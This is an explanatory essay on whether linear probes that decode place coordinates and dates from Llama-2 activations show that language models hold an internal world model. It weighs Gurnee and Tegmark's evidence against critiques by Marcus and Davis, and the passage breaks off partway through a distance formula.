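# Whether linearly decodable space and time amount to an internal world model

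## What the coordinate and date probes measure, and what "world model" can mean

A large language model is a neural network trained on enormous amounts of text to compute how likely each possible next word is. *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) examined the internal activity of Llama-2, a family of such models from Meta, and found that a linear formula could estimate from it where a named place is or when a named person died. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as evidence that the models hold the ingredients of a world model, meaning an internal structure that represents part of the world. The opposing view is that the models are "stochastic parrots", a term critics coined in 2021 for systems that recombine patterns of words without any understanding of what the words are about.

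Hardly anyone disputes the measurements. In *muddles about models*, an essay from October 2023, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had little doubt about the results but sharply disagreed with the conclusion. He also granted the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li's point about the paper, that it all depends on what one means by a "model". Weighing the evidence therefore requires knowing both what the linear formula measures and what "model" can mean.

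### From a name to a list of numbers

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. The list that a layer computes for a token is called the token's activation at that layer. An activation has 4,096 numbers in the smallest Llama-2 model and 8,192 in the largest.

Each layer adds to the list it receives. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the step as

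$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

where $h_\ell$ is the activation after layer $\ell$. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward part transforms what has already arrived at this one. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, a final matrix converts it into a probability for every token that might come next.

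Gurnee and Tegmark ran names such as "Los Angeles" and "Caspian Sea" through the model and saved the activation of the last token at every layer. They chose the last token because a Llama model processes text from left to right and has not processed the whole name until that token. Their largest dataset held 39,585 places worldwide. Two others covered the United States and New York City, and three covered time: the death years of historical figures, the release dates of songs, films and books, and the publication dates of news headlines.

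### The linear probe

A linear probe is a weighted sum that researchers fit after training to predict a chosen property from activations. The model itself stays frozen. To predict latitude, the probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight of its own and adds up the results. Gurnee and Tegmark found the weights by ridge regression:

$$\hat{W} = \arg\min_W \|Y - AW\|^2 + \lambda\|W\|^2 = (A^TA + \lambda I)^{-1}A^TY$$

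$A$ is a table of activations with one row per place and one column per number in the activation. $Y$ holds the true answers, with two columns for latitude and longitude or one for a date. $W$ holds the weights, and $\hat{W}$ is the best choice of them. The term $\|Y - AW\|^2$ is the sum of the squared errors, and $\lambda\|W\|^2$ is a penalty on large weights, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The expression on the right gives $\hat{W}$ in one step. In it, $A^T$ is $A$ with rows and columns swapped, and $I$ is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

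An invented example with activations of only two numbers shows the arithmetic. One training place lies at latitude 50 and has the activation (1, 1). Another lies at latitude 10 and has the activation (1, −1). Without a penalty, the formula gives the weights 30 and 20, which reproduce both latitudes exactly (30 + 20 = 50 and 30 − 20 = 10). With $\lambda$ = 0.5, the weights shrink to 24 and 16, and the predictions for the training places worsen to 40 and 8. But for a new place with the activation (0.5, 1) and a true latitude of 30, the shrunken weights give 28, which is closer than the 35 the unpenalised weights give. The penalty can help in this way when a perfect fit to the training places includes chance patterns that don't hold elsewhere. A real probe can fit such patterns much more easily because it has thousands of weights for each coordinate.

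This is why researchers split their data. They fit the probe on one set of places and score it on another, the test set, which played no part in the fitting. A property is linearly decodable if a linear probe can predict it on such unseen items. The usual score is R², the share of a quantity's variance that the predictions account for:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y - \hat{y})^2}{\sum (y - \bar{y})^2}$$

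with $y$ the true value, $\hat{y}$ the prediction and $\bar{y}$ the mean of the true values. Perfect prediction gives 1, and always guessing the mean gives 0. Add to the example two more test places, at latitudes 0 and −30, with activations (0.5, −0.5) and (−1, −0.5). The shrunken weights predict 28, 4 and −32 for the three. The squared errors add up to 24, the squared distances from the mean to 1,800, and R² is about 0.99. The unpenalised weights reach 0.92 on the same places.

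Errors in distance can be large even when R² is high. Gurnee and Tegmark obtained an R² of 0.91 for places around the world from the largest Llama-2 model. If the latitudes in a test set have a standard deviation of 20 degrees, an R² of 0.91 corresponds to a typical error of 6 degrees, or about 670 kilometres.

A more flexible probe, such as a deep network, might predict locations better than a linear one, but its success might show only that the probe had learned to find them, and nothing about how the language model had arranged them. Even a linear probe can memorise, though. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes a check that John Hewitt and Percy Liang devised, which involves giving every word a random label, fitting the same kind of probe to those labels, and measuring how much less accurate it is than on the real ones. The gap tended to be wider for linear probes than for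 nonlinear ones, so a good score from a linear probe is less likely to come from memorising.

A linear probe may score poorly because researchers chose the wrong property for it to predict, even though the network encodes the same information in another form. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes distinguished black pieces from white ones in its activations with 62 to 75% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 99% when researchers instead used the probes to distinguish the current player's pieces from the opponent's. Lee and colleagues therefore hold that a claim of linear decodability has a definite meaning only if it names the model, layer, property and dataset.

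### Decodable and used

If a probe predicts latitude well on unseen places, the activations contain information about latitude that a weighted sum can extract. This doesn't show whether the model uses that information. Belinkov attributes this limitation to the procedure, in which researchers train the model on its own task and then train the probe on its activations. The probe's score therefore doesn't measure how the model gets from those activations to its output.

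In the two-number example, the model's later layers might use only the first number. The probe would still give the second number a weight of 16 and predict worse without it, even though changing that number would not affect the model's output.

Something close to this happens in real networks. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences whose main verb was in the past tense. Because tense never varied, it could not help with the task. A probe still recovered tense from one such network with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on an equal amount of unfiltered data and 50% for guessing. This was largely because the networks started from word vectors that already encoded tense from earlier training. When the researchers started a network of the same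 design from random vectors, the probe's accuracy fell to about 61%, still above chance.

Those networks are old and small, but larger models show the same gap. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examined a probe that separates true from false statements using the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a nine-billion-parameter Google model. The study split the activations into many features and ranked them by how closely they aligned with the probe and, separately, by how strongly they affected the model's behaviour. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Deleting features that ranked highly on both lists flipped the model's answer in up to 27% of cases. Deleting an equal number that ranked highly only for the probe flipped it in 6%, and deleting random features flipped it in 1%. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the final layer identified the correct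 answer 74% of the time on trials where the model had just given a wrong one.

Probes can still find features that a model uses. Some of the features behind the truth probe did drive the model's answers, and Belinkov cites one study in which a model's predictions tended to follow the properties that were easiest to extract. But a probe alone cannot show whether the model uses the feature it has found. To test that, researchers need a causal intervention, in which they change an activation while the model runs and see whether the output changes. Gurnee and Tegmark give the same warning about their own probes.

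### What people mean by a world model

The idea of a world model dates back to at least 1943, when the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that the mind builds "small-scale models" of reality and uses them to anticipate events. Such a model has to represent the current state of the world and also simulate what would follow from an action, so that a person can test the action mentally before taking it. Later uses of the term often require only the representation.

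Jacob Andreas, in his lecture *Language Models as World Models* (2024), sorts models by the questions they can answer. His examples are all models of the solar system.

The simplest kind of world model is a map. A reader can use a chart of the planets' sizes and distances from the sun to work out how much farther out Saturn is than Mercury, even though the chart does not list that difference. The chart replaces a long table of such answers, but a reader cannot use it to predict where the planets will be in three weeks.

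An orrery is a mechanical model with a crank that moves the planets along their orbits. Its owner can turn it forward to see when the next eclipse will come, but the orbits are fixed in the gearing. To find out what would happen if Earth and Mars changed places, its owner would have to take the machine apart, work out new orbits and rebuild it.

A physical simulation computes the pull of every body on every other, and it can answer that question too. It accepts any starting arrangement, but it needs much more computation and a good deal of work to set up. Andreas treats being a model as a matter of degree, which depends on how rich a set of questions a device can answer and how much work its user must do outside it. He places language models between maps and orreries when they are simply generating text, and somewhat higher when they can use tools or write out intermediate steps.

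In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by acting and receiving rewards, the term has a stricter meaning. *From Masks to Worlds* (2025) traces this use to David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed in 2018 that an agent learn a simulator of its environment and plan with it. *From Tokens to States* (2026) formally defines a world model as a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a starting distribution over states, and a transition function $T$ that takes a state and an action and returns the probabilities of the possible next states. The agent plans by applying $T$ repeatedly to simulate sequences of actions before acting. Such a model goes beyond an orrery because it predicts the effects of choices. It may still fall short of Andreas's full simulation, because a function learned for one set of actions might not predict what happens if the laws of the environment change.

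*From Tokens to States* points out that every language model of the usual kind satisfies the formal definition, with the text so far as the state, the choice of the next token as the action, and appending that token as the transition. The "world" in this construction is a string of text, so a model can satisfy the definition whether or not it represents anything about France. The definition therefore cannot settle the dispute until someone specifies which states $S$ contains.

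The term has since spread well beyond planning. The survey *World Models* (2026) found no accepted definition, and noted that people now apply the term to video generators with no explicit notion of an action. Li, who co-founded World Labs, offers her own classification in the company's *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026). It distinguishes renderers, which produce what an observer would see, from simulators, which carry a state forward, and planners, which choose actions.

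Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside networks, usually mean the map when they say "world model". In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) adopt Andreas's term and call their definition "map-type". Among other conditions, it requires a network to represent the current state of the world in some nontrivial way. It doesn't cover the effects of actions.

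Suppose a probe correctly predicts the positions of Paris, Rome and Cairo from activations it was not fitted on. If a world model is a map of states, this is evidence for one, because different places produce different activations and one fixed formula turns them into a layout that resembles the globe. If a world model is a simulator, the result is not enough, because each prediction concerns one name at one moment. In reinforcement learning notation, it is evidence about the states $S$ but not the transitions $T$. No one has tested whether the model can work out where a traveller would be after flying 1,000 kilometres north from Rome, or which later dates would shift if a king had died ten years earlier. Gurnee and Tegmark accept this limit, writing that their representations are not "a dynamic causal world model in their own right". Marcus's objection that correlations are not "causal,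 semantic models" targets a stronger claim than theirs, though an early version of their abstract, which he quotes, did refer to "literal world models".

A paper map is useful because somebody reads it. In a probing experiment, the researcher's formula reads the map, but the map is useful to the language model only if the model's own later layers read it.

The two sides differ, then, over structure, use and composition. Structure is whether the activations reflect distances and directions among places, or only coarse facts, such as which country a town is in, which the probe then converts into coordinates. Use is whether the model's answers depend on what the probe decodes. Composition is whether the model can combine stored items to get answers that it has not stored, such as the distance between two towns that no text mentions together, or the consequences of moving one of them. *Map Users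 and Mapmakers* (Wu, 2026) draws similar lines between recovering location from a model's activations, showing that the system uses that information to tell places apart, and showing that it infers routes from spatial relations. Evidence for one of these does not establish the others. A model could hold an accurate layout that its later layers do not use, and another could answer many geography questions from country labels without any layout.

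## The case that the probes found a learned map and timeline

Gurnee and Tegmark considered the hypothesis that a language model, by compressing so much training text, learns a compact picture of the world behind it. They thought their results favoured this hypothesis over the view that language models are stochastic parrots.

### Why predicting text might produce a map

Predicting text well and compressing it well are the same skill. If a model gives the next word a probability of $p$, an ideal code can store that word in $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is one bit for a probability of 1/2 and about ten for 1/1,000. Better predictions therefore mean a shorter code. But a model has a limited number of weights, which must hold chemistry, recipes and French grammar as well as geography, so storing geographical facts compactly leaves more room for everything else.

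On LessWrong, a forum about AI and rationality, jacob_cannell applied this to places in a reply to Chris_Leong's *What evidence is there of LLM's containing world models?* (2023), using the question "What country is south of Chad?". A model could memorise the answer, along with the answers to thousands of similar questions. Or it could store an approximate position for each country, treat "south of" as a step in a fixed direction, and find which country lies where the step ends. The centre of Chad is near 15°N, 19°E, and a step of nine degrees south ends at 6°N, 19°E, in the Central African Republic. The same stored position would help with questions about what lies north of Chad or how far it is from Egypt.

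Storing coordinates takes far fewer numbers than storing the distance between every two places, and the difference grows quickly with the number of places. Gurnee and Tegmark's largest dataset has 39,585 places, so two coordinates for each come to 79,170 numbers. A table of pairwise distances would need about 783 million and would still lack the directions.

This comparison overstates the map's advantage, because a model gains nothing from storing distances that no text mentions. It could also save space by storing coarser facts, such as which country each town is in. Another user in the thread, ChristianKl, made the more basic objection that the argument gives a reason why a model would develop a world model but doesn't prove that any particular model uses one to answer a question.

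*Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2025) directly tested whether a model can build a layout from relations alone. The researchers scattered 1,024 invented locations over a map 100 kilometres square and wrote sentences that gave the distance and direction from one location to another, but never any coordinates. They then continued training Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model from Alibaba, on these sentences.

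After training on 80% of the pairs, the model predicted the distances for the other pairs with an average error of 0.11%. With only 40%, the error was 2.63%. The researchers always kept the two directions of a pair together, so the model could not get an answer by reversing a sentence from its training.

They also fitted a probe to the activations for most of the locations and tested it on the rest. Its average error was 1.2 kilometres, compared with 39 kilometres on the same model before the extra training, which is about the error from guessing the middle of the map every time. The probe was a small neural network, not a linear formula, but the researchers also measured the distances between activations without a probe, and these closely followed the distances on the map.

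So next-word training can produce a map from scattered relations. The conditions were unusually favourable, though, because every training sentence gave a distance and a direction. Gurnee and Tegmark tested models trained on ordinary text, which is more likely to mention that a town has a cathedral or lies in Bavaria.

### Six datasets and their scores

Gurnee and Tegmark took the places in their world dataset from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia. They kept only places whose Wikipedia articles had at least 5,000 views over three years, as a rough sign that a model would know of them. The United States dataset added counties, postcodes and colleges, and the New York City dataset listed schools, churches, bridges and public housing from city records. The historical figures dataset held up to 350 of the most famous people who died in each decade between 1000 BC and AD 2000. The entertainment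 dataset held songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020, and the headlines came from the *New York Times* between 2010 and 2020.

About a quarter of the world places had names ending in a state or province, as in "Dallas County, Iowa". Since the probe uses the activation of the last token, it would have used the activation for "Iowa", which could reveal the location. Gurnee and Tegmark rewrote such names in the form "Iowa's Dallas County", which moves the state away from the last token but still lets the model use it. They also kept all of an artist's works on the same side of the split between fitting and testing, so that the probe could not date a song from other songs by the same singer in the fitting data. They did the same for buildings in the same complex, such as New York University.

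They fitted a separate probe at every layer of nine models. Three were Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The other six, with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, came from Pythia, a family of models built for research. The table gives R² on unseen names for the smallest and largest Llama-2 models, 60% of the way through the layers. The nonlinear probe in the last column is a small neural network.

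| Dataset | Names | Llama-2-7B, linear | Llama-2-70B, linear | Llama-2-70B, nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| United States places | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| News headlines | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.746 | 0.739 |

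If the headlines are spread evenly over the decade, the probe's R² of 0.746 on them means a typical error of about a year and a half. That is impressive for a probe whose only input is the activation for a line such as "Pilgrims, Fewer and Socially Distanced, Arrive in Mecca for Annual Hajj", though a headline like this one contains a strong clue to its date.

The probes were weakest on New York City, where an R² of 0.359 means the typical error was about 80% as large as it would be from always guessing the average position. Gurnee and Tegmark had expected a poor result because most of the places are obscure. They noted that the 70-billion-parameter model had its largest relative lead over the smaller models on this dataset, and suggested that sufficiently large models might form detailed maps of individual cities.

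Obscure names may lower the other scores too. A model cannot place a village it has never learned about, and Gurnee and Tegmark had no good way to remove such names from the data. Other quirks of the data may raise or lower the scores. The places come from English Wikipedia, which favours the English-speaking world, and the United Kingdom has many more railway stations in the dataset than any other country, so a probe might learn to associate railway stations in general with Britain.

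### Ruling out other explanations

Gurnee and Tegmark ran further tests, most of them aimed at a particular way in which a probe could score well without a map.

A weighted sum of the activations can extract nearly all the information about position that Gurnee and Tegmark's more flexible, nonlinear probe can. If the model stored locations in a form that a weighted sum captures only partly, the nonlinear probe should have done much better. With 256 hidden units, it raised R² by 0.015 for world places and by 0.005 or less for United States places and historical figures. On the other three datasets it did slightly or noticeably worse, probably because it overfitted. Gurnee and Tegmark took these results as strong evidence that the model represents space and time linearly, or "at the very least" that both are linearly decodable.

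The spelling of a name can also hint at where it belongs. A town whose name ends in "-grad" is probably in eastern Europe. If the probes relied mostly on such hints, they should do almost as well on the earliest layers, where the activation still reflects little more than the token itself. Instead, the scores climbed steadily over the first half of the layers and then levelled off, which suggests that the layers retrieve information the spelling does not supply. Part of the climb must have another cause, however, because a name often runs over several tokens, and the early layers have to combine them before the model can recall anything about it.

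The scores also improved with model size. In 2021 Bastien Liétard and colleagues judged the geographic information in much smaller language models to be "limited", though the larger ones had more of it. Gurnee and Tegmark used models about a hundred times larger and found that the trend continued. They also found a large gap between the Llama-2 and Pythia families, which they suspected came from the amount of training text. Llama-2 was trained on about 2 trillion tokens and Pythia on 300 billion.

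The gap between Llama-2 and Pythia is evidence that the probe alone doesn't explain the scores. Larger models usually have longer activations, which give a probe more weights to fit, so some of the improvement with size could come from the probe. But the largest Pythia model and the smallest Llama-2 model both have activations of 4,096 numbers, so their probes had the same number of weights. The better scores on Llama-2 must come from something in the activations.

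#### Does the model need to be asked?

Gurnee and Tegmark expected a model to retrieve a place's location when it processes the name, not only when the text calls for it. The model does not yet have the text that follows, so it is useful to retrieve facts that might be relevant to any continuation.

"Language Models Represent Space and Time" tested whether the prompt affected the probe's score by putting different text before each name. Asking for a place's latitude and longitude, or a book's release date, made little or no difference. Neither did adding that a place was in the United States or New York City, which the researchers had thought might help with names like "City Hall". The model apparently retrieves the location whether or not the prompt asks for it.

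Putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the probes' scores by more than the researchers expected. Writing the names in capitals also lowered the scores, but by less. Capitals probably make the names harder to recognise, but it is less obvious why a few random tokens should disturb a stable map of the world. Gurnee and Tegmark called the representations "fairly robust" to prompting, which is accurate for sensible prompts but too strong for random tokens.

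For headlines, the only change that clearly raised the probe's score was adding a full stop and using its activation instead of the last word's. The researchers suggested that the model stores a summary of the preceding sentence at the full stop.

#### One map or several?

A probe fitted on both cities and lakes could perform well on each even if the model had no common map. The model might have one direction in its activations for the latitude of cities and an unrelated one for the latitude of lakes, and the probe could add the two together.

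To test whether different types of item have related directions, Gurnee and Tegmark fitted the probe with one type left out at a time, then scored it on that type. They did not leave out the most common types, such as cities and towns in the world dataset, because too little data would have remained to fit the probe. If the directions were unrelated, the probe should do no better than chance on the type left out.

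Gurnee and Tegmark measured the results by proximity error. For Lake Geneva, this is the share of other places whose predicted positions are closer to the lake's true position than the lake's own predicted position is. Zero is perfect and 0.5 is chance. They preferred this measure to kilometres because a miss of 500 kilometres matters much more on the crowded East Coast of the United States than in Siberia.

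For the 70-billion-parameter model, the average error on world places was 0.113 when the probe was fitted on all types and 0.147 when the type being tested was left out. The error rose from 0.173 to 0.203 for United States places and from 0.266 to 0.322 for New York City. For historical figures it stayed at 0.149. These increases are small compared with the distance to 0.5, so the types share most of whatever the probe picks up.

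Results were weaker for headlines, where the error rose from 0.144 to 0.219, and for entertainment, where it rose from 0.159 to 0.271. The entertainment predictions still put the items in roughly the right order. The researchers suspected that the probe had shifted whole types too early or too late because the books, films and songs in the dataset are distributed differently over the years. If so, the types share a timeline, but the probe gets the starting point wrong for the type left out of its training.

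#### A faint pattern or a prominent one?

A linear probe with thousands of weights for each coordinate might predict latitude by combining weak signals that play no important part in the model. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore cut the number of weights by a factor of 100 to 1,000.

The researchers used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of activations varies most. The first component is the direction of greatest variation, and each later one is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to those before it. The analysis uses no coordinates or dates. The researchers kept only the first few components and fitted the probe to those. If location accounted for only a little of the variation in the activations, this step would have removed it.

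The researchers scored the reduced probes by R², which depends on the predicted values, and by Spearman rank correlation, which depends only on their order. The rank correlation measures how well a probe ranks places from south to north, for example, or events from early to late. It rose much faster than R² as the researchers added components. They concluded that space and time account for enough of the variation to appear in the top dozen or so components, and that the probe needs the further components mainly to convert the model's own scale into degrees and years.

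A dozen components is more than the two dimensions of a map. The researchers found that the first several mostly separated types of item, such as cities from natural features, which explains why two or three were not enough. The test makes it unlikely that the probe depends on a weak signal. But it doesn't distinguish a fine-grained map from a coarse one, because a model that separated only the continents would also have a lot of geographical variation in its leading components.

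Gurnee and Tegmark considered the possibility that the model stores only country labels. They tested this by leaving whole countries out of the probes' training data, and found that accuracy on those countries fell but stayed better than chance. They also found individual neurons that responded to the location or date associated with a name, which they regarded as the best evidence that the model itself uses this information.

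Much of the appeal of their position comes from how the results fit together. An account based on the spelling of names would still have to explain why the scores rise through the layers. One based on the probe's flexibility would have to explain why more training text helps and why a probe with far fewer weights still gets the order right. A map learned from text would explain all of these results, as well as why a probe fitted without lakes can place them. The main alternative still consistent with these results is a set of coarse regional labels, which would also improve with training, appear among the leading components and apply to both cities and lakes.

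### How the claim changed

The first version of the paper, from October 2023, made a bolder claim than the later ones. Its abstract contrasted "literal world models", the phrase Marcus objected to, with "merely superficial statistics". By Marcus's count, the paper had 1.6 million views on X within days.

Tegmark went further on social media, writing "No, LLM's aren't mere stochastic parrots". Patrick Altmeyer, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, quoted the remark in *Spurious Sparks of AGI*, an essay about premature signs of artificial general intelligence. Altmeyer objected to prominent people overstating the findings, not to the findings themselves or the probing method.

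In a revised version of their paper, Gurnee and Tegmark claimed only "preliminary evidence" for a world model, and ended the abstract by saying that the models "possess basic ingredients of a world model". The abstract they presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2024 also changed the opening contrast, which was now between superficial statistics and "coherent and grounded representations that reflect the real world", a description that a static map could satisfy. In *Position*, a paper about inflated claims in AI research, Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024) acknowledged that the revision was more careful.

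The change matters because the experiments support the later wording much better. Gurnee and Tegmark now said that they did not claim to have found a dynamic causal model, and described coherent representations of space and time as something such a model would need. They still concluded in the revised discussion that, with enough data and a large enough model, predicting the next token is sufficient for learning "a literal map of the world".

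Gurnee and Tegmark also conjectured that a model keeps a set of reference points at several scales, perhaps for continents, countries and cities, and represents any other place as a mixture of the nearest ones. A town halfway between two reference points would have an activation that combines both. Larger models would have more reference points and finer scales, down to the neighbourhoods of a city. Under this conjecture, regional labels are compatible with a map, because a model might begin with separate facts about which region each place is in and gradually arrange them into a geometry. Gurnee and Tegmark suggested looking for that transition in copies of a model saved during training.

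They also conjectured that the model itself uses these coordinates to represent positions, much as a linear probe does. They had less evidence for this, and wrote that they had "barely scratched the surface" of how models learn, recall or use such representations. In preliminary experiments, their models had trouble answering basic questions about relations in space and time unless they reasoned in several steps. This made it hard to test whether changing a represented location would change an answer, because the models often had no correct answer to disrupt. Within months, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) investigated the causal question in *More than Correlation*, using two other models, DeBERTa and GPT-Neo.

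### Evidence from newer models

Meta released Llama-2 in July 2023, and even its largest version is weak by the standards of late 2026. If probe scores have kept improving with model size and training text, they should be higher for current models, and the improvement should be easiest to see for New York City. Anyone with enough computing power could check this by probing an open-weight model. Two recent studies are similar to the original experiments but don't replicate them.

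Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, worked with embedding models from OpenAI, Google and Voyage AI. An embedding model turns a whole text into one list of numbers, mainly so that search engines can compare texts. The researchers had no access to the activations inside these models and fitted no probe. They chose pairs of texts from opposite ends of a period, subtracted one embedding from the other, and added up the differences:

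$$d = \sum_{(p_1, p_2)} (p_1 - p_2)$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the embeddings of the two texts in a pair, and $d$ is a direction that should run along the timeline. They then scored every text by the cosine of the angle between its embedding and $d$, which is highest when the embedding points the same way as $d$.

This method fits no weights, so it is far less able than a probe to create a pattern that isn't there. It put the State of the Union addresses from 1988 to 2019 in what the researchers called a rather accurate chronological order. They grouped the speeches by the president's party so that the pairs would differ in date but not in politics. They also reported meaningful geographic structure.

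This is good evidence that order in time is a prominent feature of such embeddings, which agrees with Gurnee and Tegmark's component analysis. It is weaker evidence that the model has learned a timeline, because a State of the Union address is full of the wars, laws and people of its year. Texts from neighbouring years will therefore resemble one another even if the model has no information about dates. A bare name such as "Dante Alighieri" contains far fewer clues. The models are also not all new. OpenAI released ada-002, one of the two that the researchers treated as representative, in 2022.

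In *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned more recent language models (Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B and gpt-oss-20b) to write descriptions of locations in Los Angeles and London. They used text from Airbnb listings and left out whole areas of each city for testing. Some versions of the models received a location as ordinary text, such as a latitude and longitude, while another received it as a list of 144 numbers designed so that nearby locations have similar lists.

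Coordinates in text worked best for recalling descriptions from the training data, but the specially designed numbers worked better than text coordinates in areas the training had not covered. Probes at successive layers also gave results consistent with a spatial arrangement inside the models. These results provide little evidence about what the models had learned from ordinary text, because the researchers supplied the location in a form that already preserved distances. A spatial arrangement in the later activations could have come from that input.

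The models' performance before the extra training is more informative about the original question. All three did badly at describing locations in the two cities. Qwen3.5 and gpt-oss scored below a baseline that picked a random description from the training data, and Gemma 4 scored only slightly above it. Chu and colleagues inferred that the models had limited geographic knowledge of these cities.

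The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. The scores measured how closely a description resembled the wording and meaning of a real listing, and a randomly chosen listing already has the right style. Saying what stands at a given latitude and longitude is also the reverse of the task that Gurnee and Tegmark's probes perform, and a model might fail at it while still knowing where a named street is. Even so, the result gives no sign that models of this size have learned the detailed city maps that Gurnee and Tegmark expected from larger ones.

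## The case that the probes found facts attached to names

A linear probe locates each name separately and never has to relate Dallas to Chicago. Critics of the paper think the model may contain only separate facts about many names, including their locations, rather than a map.

Marcus made the best-known version of this argument in his October 2023 essay. People mention Dallas and Austin in sentences about Texas, and Chicago and Milwaukee in sentences about the Great Lakes, so a system that tracks which words occur together will treat neighbouring cities alike. Researchers had been recovering rough geography from text with much simpler methods since at least 2009. Marcus concluded that a correlation between where cities are and what people write about them is "no substitute for a map". He also pointed out that the paper's opening figure places a fair number of North American cities in the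 Atlantic.

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, offered a tongue-in-cheek comparison with Google Search. The number of pages a search finds can track physical reality. For example, more pages probably describe dropped glasses breaking than floating. But nobody serious thinks the search engine has a model of physics, and Marcus added that hit counts could not guide a household robot. Melanie Mitchell's essay *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* lists Kambhampati among the researchers who attribute the success of language models to "approximate retrieval" from a vast store of training text.

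The comparison shows that correlating with the world is not enough to make something a model of it. But it fits the probes less well in one respect, because each hit count requires a separate search, while a single formula located thousands of places that Gurnee and Tegmark had not used to fit it. The language model therefore stores whatever information it has about places in a common format.

The misplaced cities are also weak evidence against a world model, since early sea charts put coastlines far from their true positions and were still maps. Marcus, in *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models* (2025), agreed that a world model can be inaccurate or incomplete. He defined one as a persistent, stable and updatable internal representation of some set of things in the world. His examples include an ant that tracks its position as it wanders so that it can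 walk straight home, and a database of people and their addresses.

In 2025 Marcus complained, in part, that language models lack even a reliable database, which is a lookup table. ChatGPT had called the American actor Harry Shearer British, although Wikipedia gives his birthplace as Los Angeles. For location, the probing results count against this complaint, because sensible changes to the prompt hardly affected the probes' accuracy, although random tokens did. A more serious criticism is that even a reliable lookup table is not a map.

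### The displaced city

Marcus had asked Ernest Davis, a computer scientist and his co-author on the book *Rebooting AI*, what he thought of the paper. Davis proposed asking the model for the distance between a city that the probe had put in the ocean and one that it had placed correctly. If the model uses the decoded positions, its answer should contain the same mistake. Davis would "bet very long odds" that it doesn't, and he would take that as evidence that the model is not using the map. He added that anyone who denied that this was evidence would have to explain why.

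Scranton, Pennsylvania, is about 1,200 kilometres from Peoria, Illinois. Suppose a probe puts Peoria in the right place but Scranton at 50°W, in the Atlantic, about 3,300 kilometres from Peoria. If the model gives the distance as 3,300 kilometres, it is probably working from the decoded position, whereas if it gives 1,200, it got the distance in some other way. The pair has to be obscure enough that the model is unlikely to have memorised the distance.

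Newark, New Jersey, lies close to the sea, so a location estimate that is typically wrong by hundreds of kilometres can't settle whether the city is on land. If a model's output correctly places Newark on land, it must depend on something else, perhaps the stored fact that Newark is a city in New Jersey. Marcus reports Davis's point that being able to approximate a feature such as location doesn't mean being able to draw reliable inferences from it.

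One explanation of the kind Davis asked for is that the probe may have misread a position that the model represents correctly. Linear probes fitted by least squares make one such error systematically, because their imperfect predictions are pulled towards the mean of the data. On average, a place's predicted distance from the mean is only R² times its true distance. If R² for longitude is 0.91 and the mean longitude is 0°, places at New York's longitude, 74°W, will be predicted at about 67°W on average. At New York's latitude, that is about 560 kilometres east of the city, in open sea.

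Larger displacements may come from shared names. There is a Boston in Massachusetts, at 71°W, and another in Lincolnshire, at 0°. If the activation for "Boston" contained features of both in equal measure, a weighted sum would put it at about 36°W, in the middle of the Atlantic. The error would come from averaging two places on land, not from the model representing Boston as a place in the ocean. The rest of a sentence would usually make clear which Boston was meant.

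Gurnee and Tegmark also found evidence that some of the error comes from the probe. When they trained the probe without any data from a particular country, it tended to place that country in the right direction relative to other places but at the wrong absolute position. They inferred that the probe had memorised how to convert the model's own coordinates into degrees, and that this conversion failed for countries missing from the training data.

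The nonlinear probe barely improved on the linear one, so much of the error is probably in the activations at the probed layer. The model might still get a more accurate position from other layers or from earlier words in the text.

Davis's test is therefore more informative if the model repeats the probe's mistake, which would be strong evidence that it uses the decoded position. If the model gives the right distance, either it doesn't use the map or the probe is inaccurate. Researchers could learn more by repeating the test on many cities and comparing the errors in the model's distances with the errors in the decoded positions. If the errors in the decoded positions came only from the probe, they would be unrelated to the errors in the distances. Some correlation could still arise if the model doesn't use the map, since a model trained on little text about a town will do badly on both.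 Experiments that change a decoded position while the model runs avoid this problem.

### What a lookup cannot answer

In per-entity lookup, a system retrieves the features stored for one name and computes nothing over relations between names. A usable world model must also give distances and directions for any pair of names, accept a correction to one of them, and work out what would follow if a place were somewhere else.

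Take three cities, with coordinates rounded to whole degrees: Madrid (40°N, 4°W), Rome (42°N, 12°E) and Cairo (30°N, 31°E). A lookup and a model both store these six numbers. The model also has a rule for distance, which at this scale can be approximately

$$d \approx 111\sqrt{(\Delta\varphi)^2 + (\Delta\lambda\cos\bar{\varphi})^2}$$

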